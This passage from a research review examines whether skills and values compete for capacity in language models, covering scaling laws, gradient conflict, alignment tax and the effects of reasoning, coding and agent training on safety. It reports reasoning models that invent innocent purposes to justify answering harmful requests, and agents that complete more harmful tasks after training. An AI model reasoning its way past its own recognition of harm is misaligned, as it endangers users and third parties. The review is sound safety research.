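This network has enough capacity for both tasks, because both errors are zero at $x=0$, $y=-2$. Ordinary gradient descent would eventually reach that point, even though some of its steps make chat worse. But suppose the network also has to learn coding, with an error that is zero only when $x+y=0$. No values of $x$ and $y$ make all three errors zero, so training ends at a compromise where the gradients still conflict. Adding a third parameter $z$ that affects only coding would fix this. If the coding error were zero when $x+y+z=0$, then setting $z=2$ would make all three errors zero at $x=0$, $y=-2$.

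A negative cosine therefore can't tell an experimenter whether the network is short of capacity.

### How large a network must be before two data types help each other

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, tried to predict how large a model must be before training on two types of data together stops harming its performance on each. They turned text, code, speech, images and molecules into tokens and ran more than 250 experiments. They counted two datasets as different types if a model trained on one had more than three times as much difficulty predicting the other, which makes code a different type from ordinary text.

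By their definition, two types compete if one model trained on both does worse than two separate models of the same size, each trained on as many tokens of its own type. The opposite case is synergy. Their formula for the joint model's error is

$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i+L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{(D_i+D_j)^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The first term is the average error of the two separate models. $C_{ij}$ is the most that the information shared by the two types can reduce that error. The last two terms are the error that competition adds, which shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ and the amounts of data $D_i$ and $D_j$ grow. Synergy begins when $C_{ij}$ exceeds the sum of those two terms, and Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where they are equal the competition barrier.

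They fitted the formula to seven pairs of data types, including code with text and speech with text, using models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model of 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a slightly larger model, with 30 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens of speech and text. It crossed the barrier and did better than models trained on speech or text alone.

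That was a demanding test because the formula had to predict results for a model more than four times larger than any used to fit it. But crossing the barrier means only that sharing helps more than it hurts. The joint model still has to fit both types of data into the same number of parameters that each separate model used for one. The formula also averages the errors on the two types, so a large gain on text could hide a loss on speech. A developer who applied this test to skills and values might find synergy on average even though the model's values had become coarser.

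Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that models often learn one data type at a time. While training on speech and text, a 2.7-billion-parameter model made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps, although its average error fell smoothly. Such pauses became rarer as models grew, perhaps because a larger model has enough capacity to improve at everything at once. Someone who tested a small model during a pause might wrongly conclude that the other data type had stopped it from learning.

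### What newer formulas changed

A formula from 2026 separates the cost of sharing a network from the effects of one data type on another. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on text, images and audio, in 268 runs. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, their formula for the error on data type $m$ is

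$$L_m = E_m + \frac{A_m}{\left(N e^{c_m(1-h_m)}\right)^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{B_m}{\left(D_m e^{\sum_k v_{k\to m}h_k}\right)^{\beta_m}}$$

where $h_m$ is the share of the training data that belongs to type $m$. A negative $c_m$ means that the other data types leave fewer parameters effectively available to this one. A negative $v_{k\to m}$ means that data of type $k$ makes each token of type $m$ less useful.

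The fitted $c_m$ was negative for all three types. For a type that makes up 10% of the data, the formula gives an effective model size of 66% of the real size for text, 47% for images and 19% for audio. In the 8.3-billion-parameter model, audio at that share would do about as well as it would alone in a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The fitted numbers also imply that the part of the audio error due to limited model size is about 70% higher than without sharing. Halving that extra error would take a model eight or nine times larger.

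The formula has no counterpart to $C_{ij}$. Khandelwal and colleagues measure the error on each type separately, and they reason that other data shouldn't lower the error on text once a model has unlimited text and capacity. In their fit, text and images also made each other's tokens less useful. For that pair, the formula predicts that the harm from training on both shrinks as models and datasets grow, but there is no barrier beyond which it becomes a benefit.

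The largest harm was to audio from training with images, while audio had no reliable effect on text or images. When Khandelwal and colleagues split the image results, they found that text helped models understand images but made them worse at generating them. A single image score could hide these opposite effects, as could a values score that combined recognising a moral problem with acting well on it.

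The experiments measured only the total error on each data type, so separating the effects of capacity and transfer depends on the formula. Leaving out one model size at a time also moved the capacity estimate for audio from −1.87 to an average of −1.47. But all three estimates stayed negative, and the estimated penalty shrinks in larger models, as expected if capacity is short.

The models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The paper's analysis of which experts the tokens used found that images and text did not settle in different experts. Another part of the paper nonetheless credits this design with isolating the data types from each other.

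Eight of the formula's nine predictions for three new training runs were within 2.6% of the observed error. The ninth was for a model that Khandelwal and colleagues had trained only on text before switching it to a mixture with 20% text. Its error on text rose sharply and didn't settle. In a similar run with 80% text, the prediction was accurate. A formula fitted to data mixed from the start can therefore fail to predict the damage when a developer adds a lot of new data later.

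Some abilities also require examples that combine two types of data. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. One task was to add a pictured digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, which requires both the picture and the recording. Extra unpaired pictures and recordings didn't help with this task. The networks performed at chance until they had trained on roughly 2,900 different pairs, with about 40,000 exposures in total.

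The order of training also mattered. When the pairs all came first, networks learned the task and then forgot it during the unpaired training. When the pairs came last, networks learned the task, but their error fell only a quarter as much as when the pairs were spread throughout. If values and skills work similarly, a model might learn to program from one dataset and to be honest from another, yet still fail to report a flaw in its own code. More parameters wouldn't necessarily fix this, because no training example would have taught it to do both at once. Ma and Narayanan held model size fixed in their main experiments, so they can't tell whether larger models need fewer pairs.

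### Chat and mathematics, in either order

RL on several subjects is closer to how developers train current models. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with two passes of RL on mathematics and two on chat, trying both orders. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scored the chat answers.

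The model that learned mathematics first ended 9.6 points worse at chat than a model trained only on chat, while the model that learned chat first ended only 1.3 points worse at mathematics than a model trained only on mathematics. Both gaps are in the skill learned second, so they measure how much the first stage hindered later learning rather than how much the model forgot. Cai and colleagues think mathematics training made the model's answers less varied, so it had fewer different replies to learn from during chat training. Chat training made the answers more varied.

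The chat-first model also showed forgetting. Its chat score had dropped to 41.0 by the end of its mathematics training, while the reported gaps imply that a model trained only on chat scored 47.9. So on Qwen, training on chat first hurt the chat score slightly less than training on it second. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were very different.

| Average score | Qwen: maths | Qwen: chat | Llama: maths | Llama: chat |
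|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Both mixed together | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with surgery in each module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Llama's chat score was 31.0 when chat was trained last and −0.1 when mathematics was (one of the chat tests allows negative scores). Cai and colleagues recommend training chat first, but Llama did much worse overall with that order, so the best order evidently depends on the model. The Llama result is worrying for values because chat is the closest thing in these experiments to training good conduct, and training sometimes ends with a long round of mathematics, as it did for OLMo 2.

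Mixing the two subjects in every batch avoided a fixed order but led to gradient conflict. The conflict varied a lot between modules, the components that make up the network's layers, and gradient surgery on the whole network at once can hold back modules that have no conflict. Cai and colleagues therefore applied surgery to each module separately. This beat whole-network surgery only slightly, by 0.7 points on the overall average for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

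Modular surgery raised Qwen's chat score from 38.0 with plain mixing to 50.6, above the 47.9 of a model trained only on chat. It also slightly improved Qwen's mathematics. The network size and training data were unchanged, so most of the damage from plain mixing can't have come from a lack of capacity.

### Damage that the gradients don't reveal

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) found serious interference between tasks whose gradients hardly conflicted. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on code, mathematics, general questions and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score was 66.5 after the mathematics stage, 59.9 after general questions and 57.7 after creative writing. Yet when they trained on all four subjects together, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and general-question gradients, measured over the whole network,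 stayed close to zero.

Part of the explanation is that some modules consistently conflicted while others consistently agreed, and these effects cancelled out in the total. Ding and colleagues also compared models trained on one subject each. The neurons that changed most during training on mathematics were mostly different from those that changed most during training on general questions. But by one measure of overlap, about half of the neurons most active in either subject were active in both. Training on general questions could therefore disrupt mathematics by changing neurons that the model uses for mathematics but that training on mathematics changed little.

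The other part concerns what a gradient can measure. The change in the error on mathematics after later training moves the parameters by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta L = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient for mathematics before the move and $\bar{H}$ describes how sharply the error curves along the way. In the two-parameter network, mathematics has a gradient of zero once training has brought $x$ to 0, so it can't conflict with anything. If chat training then moves $x$ to 0.5, the error on mathematics still rises from 0 to 0.5. Moving $y$ by the same amount does no harm. A small change can thus do a lot of damage if it goes in a direction to which the earlier skill is sensitive. In the real model, the error on mathematics curved four to seven times more sharply along a direction that Ding and colleagues selected from the later changes than along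 comparable random directions.

A short return to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 57.7 to 66.0, with little change in the other subjects. Resetting a selected 9.8% of the parameters, without any training, recovered 57% of the mathematics performance lost during the questions stage. So a network of this size could hold all four skills at once. The later stages had overwritten or masked the mathematics skill, and a small correction restored most of it.

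Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *One Step, One Lead* that the cosine between gradients poorly predicts later damage. The gradients of two subjects agreed in nine of 16 trials, but some of those trials still ended in substantial harm. The researchers suggest that successive updates partly undo each other. For example, one step might make a word less likely and the next make it more likely again. The amount of this backtracking correlated with later damage at 0.40, while the gradient measures had slightly negative correlations. With so few trials, the true correlation for backtracking could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69, so this explanation is tentative.

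### When joint training looks harmless

Researchers disagree about how much joint RL reduces performance. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B either on one subject at a time or on four together. The jointly trained model was clearly worse than the single-subject models in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in code. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference in a model of the same size trained on mathematics, code, science, following instructions and using tools. The jointly trained model beat the specialist in the relevant subject on six of nine tests, even though it trained for 1,000 steps across all five subjects and each specialist trained for 400 steps on one.

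The second experiment began with 14 million sample answers covering all these subjects, which may have prepared the network better. It also did not include RL on chat, where both Cai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues found large losses. Neither difference fully explains why mathematics performance fell in one experiment and rose in the other.

The favourable result also came with a loss that the nine tests didn't detect. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could read its own full solutions and judge whether they were right. Before RL, the model averaged 83.3 on this task. The specialists scored between 77.0 and 91.1, but the jointly trained model scored only 58.1. It was especially bad at judging whether it had followed instructions. Its score on that part fell from 72.3 to 27.5, even though it followed instructions better than before. The model had improved at everything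 the developer rewarded but had become much worse at judging its own solutions, which the developer hadn't rewarded. Nuanced values could deteriorate in the same way.

A lack of capacity doesn't explain this loss either. When the researchers merged the specialists' parameters into one network of the same size, it scored 82.3 at judging its own solutions. The best merged model also nearly matched the jointly trained one on the nine tests, averaging 61.0 against 61.2. Joint training evidently used the parameters less effectively than merging did.

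None of the four RL studies tested how interference changes with model size. Cai and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but from different families. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the gap in a 4-billion-parameter model and tested their remedy on a 30-billion-parameter model, but didn't compare the gap at both sizes. The evidence about capacity comes from the repairs, which restored a skill without enlarging the network. They rule out capacity as the main cause only for two to five subjects and fairly short training. They can't show whether the same network would have room for twenty subjects, or for moral distinctions that none of the tests covered.

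Applying gradient surgery in every run of the size-by-breadth experiment might help to answer that question. It would remove much of the conflict between gradients at each step, so any remaining interaction would be much more likely to come from limited capacity.

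## What alignment training costs models of different sizes

When developers train a model to behave well, its scores on other tests sometimes fall. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines this loss, the alignment tax, as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\Phi$ is its score on a set of general tests. A negative tax means alignment training improved the score. If networks were too small for both skills and values, adding values should reduce skills, most of all in small networks. Comparing the tax at several sizes is therefore a partial test of capacity competition.

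An alignment tax is hard to interpret without knowing how safe the model became. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring how much capability a model has lost when it reaches a fixed safety target. Published studies define safety differently, so their alignment taxes aren't directly comparable.

### From 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared seven models from the AI company Anthropic, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They mostly used a prompt instead of training. Before each question, they placed 4,600 words of invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python coding, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting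 the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly worsened results, and the effect didn't depend much on model size.

A shortage of storage can't explain the coding loss, because a prompt doesn't change any parameters. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confused the small models. They also warned that stronger alignment methods might make large models perform worse too.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a stronger method on models in the same size range. People chose the better of two answers, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and its scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. After this training, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters had lower average scores across seven language tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher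 when given only the question, and about the same when also given worked examples. Coding scores followed the same pattern, although the human feedback contained hardly any code.

Bai and colleagues didn't find this very surprising. They wrote that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability," and larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less. In their view, a large network can learn many skills, including good conduct, without sacrificing one for another.

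This pattern could come from a shortage of capacity in the small models, or from overwriting that does more damage in small networks. Bai and colleagues also collected the feedback using models with 52 billion parameters, so their preference models learned to judge answers like those a large model writes. This may have made the training less suitable for small models.

The gains in large models also make small losses harder to see. Alignment training can make a model better at following a test's instructions, which could outweigh a slight loss of knowledge. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. They may have lost a few facts, or following instructions better may not help a model recall facts.

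Bai and colleagues came closer to measuring competition between two aims in another experiment, where they trained preference models on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. A preference model trained on only one did far worse than chance on the other. When they made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the model with 52 billion.

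They suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so can apply the right standard to each. But these models only judged answers, and a model that recognises a good answer won't necessarily give one.

### Losses in newer models

An alignment tax can still appear in models of several billion parameters. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the helpfulness comparisons released by Bai and colleagues. The model's alignment score rose by 3.8 points, but its average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following fell by 5.4 points, to 71.5.

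Canale's review of earlier work describes two ways to reduce the alignment tax without enlarging the network. One is to mix pretraining text into the alignment training, and the other is to average the model's parameters from before and after that training. If such remedies recover most of the lost skill, overwriting was probably the main cause of the loss.

The losses can be much larger in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that had become much more likely to answer harmful requests after its reasoning training. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, using either DirectRefusal or SafeChain data. Each DirectRefusal example contained a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, while each SafeChain example contained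 a long chain of thought before the answer. The reasoning score is the average score on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |

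DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the 31-point loss, because 1,000 near-identical refusals contain very little to store. Even at 1,000 bits each, they would take up less than 0.002% of the roughly 64 billion bits that a network of this size can hold.

The loss in reasoning also didn't always come with a gain in safety. When Huang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its science score fell from 49.5 to 41.4, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. All their models were the same size and used the same underlying network, so the study can't show how the loss in reasoning changes with size.

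### The same safety training with a smaller tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the DirectRefusal data. Fine-tuning the whole network made the models safer but worse at reasoning, as Huang and colleagues had found. Training low-rank adapters instead made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, and rank-1 adapters were enough. A few reasoning scores still fell slightly, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

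Full fine-tuning had changed the 14-billion-parameter model in many more directions than refusal needed. By a measure called stable rank, most layers had changed in about 40 to 100 directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that the unnecessary changes damaged reasoning, and their analysis of a simplified linear model gives

$$\text{damage to the old skill} \;\propto\; \frac{r - r^*}{k}$$

where $r$ is the rank of the adapter, $r^*$ is the rank that the new task needs, and $k$ is the number of dimensions that the old skill uses. This formula applies when $r$ is at least $r^*$. A skill spread over many dimensions loses little from a few unnecessary changes.

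Adapters did not work well when the skill to protect was following instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to the small number of dimensions that instruction following uses. A simpler reason may be that refusing a request contradicts the habit of doing what the user asks.

The reasoning results are good evidence that these networks had room for both reasoning and refusal. They don't show that the networks had room for nuanced values, because every request in the training data and the safety tests was harmful.

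Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, fine-tuned five models of different sizes that had been distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers). They used 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about written safety policies before answering. The models became much safer, and their average scores on five reasoning tests changed little.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Change |
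|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.2 | 43.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 60.4 | 57.4 | −3.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 56.3 | 55.2 | −1.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 70.2 | 68.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 |

Only the largest model's average score rose after safety training, as in the older studies, but the smallest model's fell less than the second smallest's. Differences this small may be noise. One of the five tests has just 30 questions, and the smallest model answered two fewer of them correctly afterward. Those two questions alone lower its average by 1.3 points, which is more than its overall loss.

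Huang and colleagues had also tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its science score fell by 15 points after training on DirectRefusal and by one point after training on SafeChain. Both groups trained the model for five passes over 1,000 examples, so neither its size nor the number of examples explains why the drop varied so much. Wang and colleagues took smaller training steps, and their examples came from DeepSeek-R1 itself.

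The source of the safety examples may matter a great deal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models lost more reasoning ability when the safety data was less like their own writing. Rewriting the DirectRefusal data to resemble the model's writing improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over ordinary fine-tuning on the original data, while preserving safety. The same mismatch could also explain part of the performance loss that Bai and colleagues found in small models, whose feedback came from much larger ones.

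### How size affects safety itself

Small models may have trouble learning good conduct even when learning it doesn't weaken their skills. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, where all sizes had the same kind of alignment training. It concludes that complex safety behaviour requires a minimum size, below which models may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. It also found that the method of alignment mattered more than size. However, small models are worse at understanding requests in general, so their unsafe answers needn't mean that skills had used up the capacity needed for values.

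Canale measured how much training it takes to correct a model. In a pilot study of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, he recorded the computing power needed to bring each fault down to a fixed rate without lowering a general knowledge score by more than two points. He fitted the results with

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where $B$ is the computing power needed and $N$ the number of parameters. The exponent was −0.05 for false answers, so the largest models needed about as much as the smallest. It was 0.48 for risky dispositions that the models stated when asked, which means that a model 100 times larger needs about nine times as much. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the estimate of 0.89 was too uncertain to show whether the burden grows more slowly than the model.

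The first two results are mildly encouraging, since larger models took little to correct relative to their size. But Canale trained only low-rank adapters and tested the models on questions with two possible answers, which a model with coarse values could still get right every time.

### Truthfulness and reasoning in 63 base models

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, uses "alignment tax" in a different sense. He compared 63 base models, which have had no alignment training, from 16 families. Within each family, he calculated how much truthfulness changed for each point gained in reasoning as the models grew:

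$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}}$$

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. In most families, $\gamma$ was negative among small models and positive among large ones. It changed sign at about 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family, 1.7 billion in BLOOM, 3.5 billion in Pythia and 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3, whose developers trained them on carefully selected data, showed no such conflict at any size tested.

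Amin thinks that the step turning a model's internal state into word predictions is too narrow in some networks to express both reasoning and truthfulness. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the similarity between the representations of the two abilities fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at this step, and rose to 0.805 when he made the step wider. But in a smaller Pythia model the same step increased the similarity, which a simple lack of width wouldn't predict.

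Amin also divided every score by the model's width, and in five families the negative correlation became strongly positive. He acknowledges that dividing by a shared, growing number can create a false correlation. Suppose a model becomes eight times wider, its HellaSwag score rises from 30 to 60, and its TruthfulQA score falls from 25 to 20. After dividing by relative width, the HellaSwag score falls from 30 to 7.5 and the TruthfulQA score falls from 25 to 2.5, so the two scores now move in the same direction.

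The evidence for a change of direction is weaker than it looks from the number of models. Pythia has eight models and Falcon only three, which gives two values of $\gamma$. The 95% confidence interval for Pythia's turning point runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model, at 12 billion. Amin also reports a correlation of −0.989 between the two scores across all eight Pythia models. The correlation could hardly be so close to −1 if truthfulness had clearly risen in the largest ones. He wrote the paper alone at his own lab, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

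The pattern also rests on a single test of truthfulness. Askell and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA was designed so that larger models would do worse. Among small models, the larger ones may therefore score lower because they are better at repeating popular mistakes. The prompt Askell and colleagues used seemed to reverse this trend, so the larger models probably already had much of the knowledge they needed to answer truthfully. Selected training data may simply contain fewer misconceptions to learn.

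### Why a small tax doesn't show that values are safe

The alignment tax measures how much a model's skills decline when it learns values, while the worry about capacity competition is mainly that learning skills will weaken its values. These effects could differ greatly in size, because value training probably adds far less to what a network must store than mid-training on code does. A 52-billion-parameter model that learns good conduct without losing skills might still lose fine moral distinctions when it trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of code. Alignment training also usually came last in these studies, so it could overwrite skills, but no later training could overwrite the values.

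A model might even have a low alignment tax because it learned coarse values. The rank-1 adapters showed that a small change to a network is enough to make it refuse harmful requests. Teaching it the exceptions may require a larger change, which might reduce its capabilities more. A developer who chose a training method only for its low tax and low rate of harmful answers could therefore choose one that teaches the blunt rule without the exceptions.

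None of these studies measured whether a model's moral distinctions became coarser as its skills broadened. Bai and colleagues expected that alignment training could come before training for other objectives, but noted that they hadn't demonstrated this directly.

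## What reasoning, coding and agent training does to values

Most studies of the alignment tax measure how training values affects the skills a model already has. Fewer experiments measure how later skills training affects values, and nearly all of those count refusals of harmful requests, so they detect a loss of safety much better than a loss of nuance.

### Agents trained on harmless tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to act as agents, using only demonstrations of harmless tasks. They trained three open models on web navigation and coding, and two commercial models on coding only. They then gave each agent separate sets of ordinary and harmful tasks.

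| Agent, before → after training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Web:** Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| **Coding:** Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
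| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training, but refusal rates did not all move in the same direction. After web training, Llama refused far less often, while GLM and Qwen refused slightly more. The percentages fit a test of 63 harmful tasks, which would make GLM's increase a single task. Before training, these agents completed at most 5.5% of ordinary web tasks, so they probably also failed at harmful tasks that they were willing to attempt, which could make their values look better than they were. Web training may have made GLM and Qwen more competent without making them more willing to do harm.

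Coding training is better evidence of a real loss, because refusals fell in all five models, though only by three points in GPT-4o mini. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper lists no refusals for the trained Llama web agent.

Hahm and colleagues then restored many refusals without retraining by adding a short phrase to the start of the agents' replies. They used an automated search to find a phrase that made an agent refuse harmful tasks but still carry out ordinary ones. Refusal rates rose by an average of 68.3% in web navigation and 44.6% in coding, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8%. One phrase could hardly affect the two kinds of task so differently unless the agents could still tell them apart. This suggests that training changed the agents' behaviour without erasing their representation of the difference, which a lack of capacity wouldn't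 explain.

Training can also change how an agent acts while its ordinary refusals stay the same. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used RL to teach a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. The trained models scored within a point of the originals on refusing harmful requests. But in a diagnostic test of what they searched for, the safety of their queries fell at every model size, by as much as 69.6% relative to the original models.

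RL rewarded queries that closely matched the question, whereas earlier training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a harmless query, for example one about the legal consequences. These habits conflict however large the network is. The harmful tendency also existed before RL. Yang and colleagues found an internal direction in the original models that affected how safe their queries were, and RL gradually moved the queries towards its harmful end.

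When the researchers added a penalty for moving that way, the models regained their original level of safety within 200 training steps and answered questions just as accurately. The networks were no larger and the training data was still harmless, so they had enough capacity for both safety and accuracy. RL had overwritten safe behavior that its reward did not reinforce.

### Reasoning models that still recognise harm

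Reasoning training can weaken refusals much more. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The models had learned to reason from harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code. The chat models they started from gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

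Yet when asked to classify the same requests, the reasoning models labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought included an argument against refusing. Often the model assumed an innocent purpose that the user had not mentioned. In more than 85% of these cases, it had also noted that the request was harmful or illegal.

The reasoning models kept their moral knowledge but gave it less weight when they acted, a change that would not have shown up on an ethics quiz. Nuanced judgement includes considering innocent reasons for a request, since a question about poisons might come from a novelist. The models could still do this, but they imagined such reasons for requests they plainly should have refused.

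A shortage of capacity probably isn't the cause. One affected model, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Even at 10,000 bits each, these would take up less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter network's capacity. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of the 7-billion-parameter version, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability.

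Fifty examples are unlikely to be enough to teach a network what harm is, but they may have taught it to act on what it had already learned about harm, or just to follow a crude rule.

The training method seems to matter a great deal. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared RL on problems with checkable answers to supervised training on worked solutions. On average across five sets of harmful prompts, RL lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points, while supervised training raised it by about 25 points. The table gives the results for the largest set (1,000 prompts).

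| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Worked solutions (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Worked solutions (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | RL on mathematics, two algorithms | 62.6% | 52.6% and 38.0% |

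The average makes RL look slightly better than it was. The improvement came mainly from Qwen2.5 Math 7B, which gave so many harmful answers before training that it had little safety to lose. In the instruction-tuned models, RL on mathematics made harmful answers somewhat more common on these prompts. It still did much less damage to the 32-billion-parameter model than training on worked solutions did. Since the model size was the same, that difference must come from the training.

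Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RL might preserve safety. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways, and that response $r$ has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. RL with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model ideally multiplies the probability of each response by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The change in average safety then satisfies

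$$|\Delta\,\text{safety}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's responses. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

This argument assumes that the network can reach the ideal solution for every prompt, which a network short of capacity might not be able to do. The theory therefore gives a condition under which the reward itself does no harm, but it doesn't address competition for capacity.

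Comparing model sizes is more relevant, because a shortage of capacity should hurt the smaller model more. RL on mathematics raised harmful answers by 2.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. But the three-point gap has a standard error of about two points, if the scores are independent, and neither size did consistently worse on the four smaller sets of prompts. The larger model's penalty for drifting was also ten times as strong. The experiment gives no sign that size protects refusals, but it is too small to rule that out.

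It is also unclear how far the favourable result for RL generalises. The affected models in Yong and Bach's study include two groups that learned to reason through RL alone. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, which might account for some of the difference between the two studies.

### Compassion and political stances

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, came closer to measuring nuance. They mid-trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion for animals. They then trained copies of the model on coding or on general helpfulness, using either 5,000 supervised examples or RL with 1,500 prompts. They used another model to judge the copies' answers to 30 English questions on up to 13 aspects, such as whether the answers acknowledged that animals can feel.

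In one question, a farmer asked about culling the several hundred wild horses on his land. The model with supervised helpfulness training explained how to organise a cull. The model with supervised coding training also said culling might work best, but it noted that culling is hard to do humanely and suggested fertility control and rehoming.

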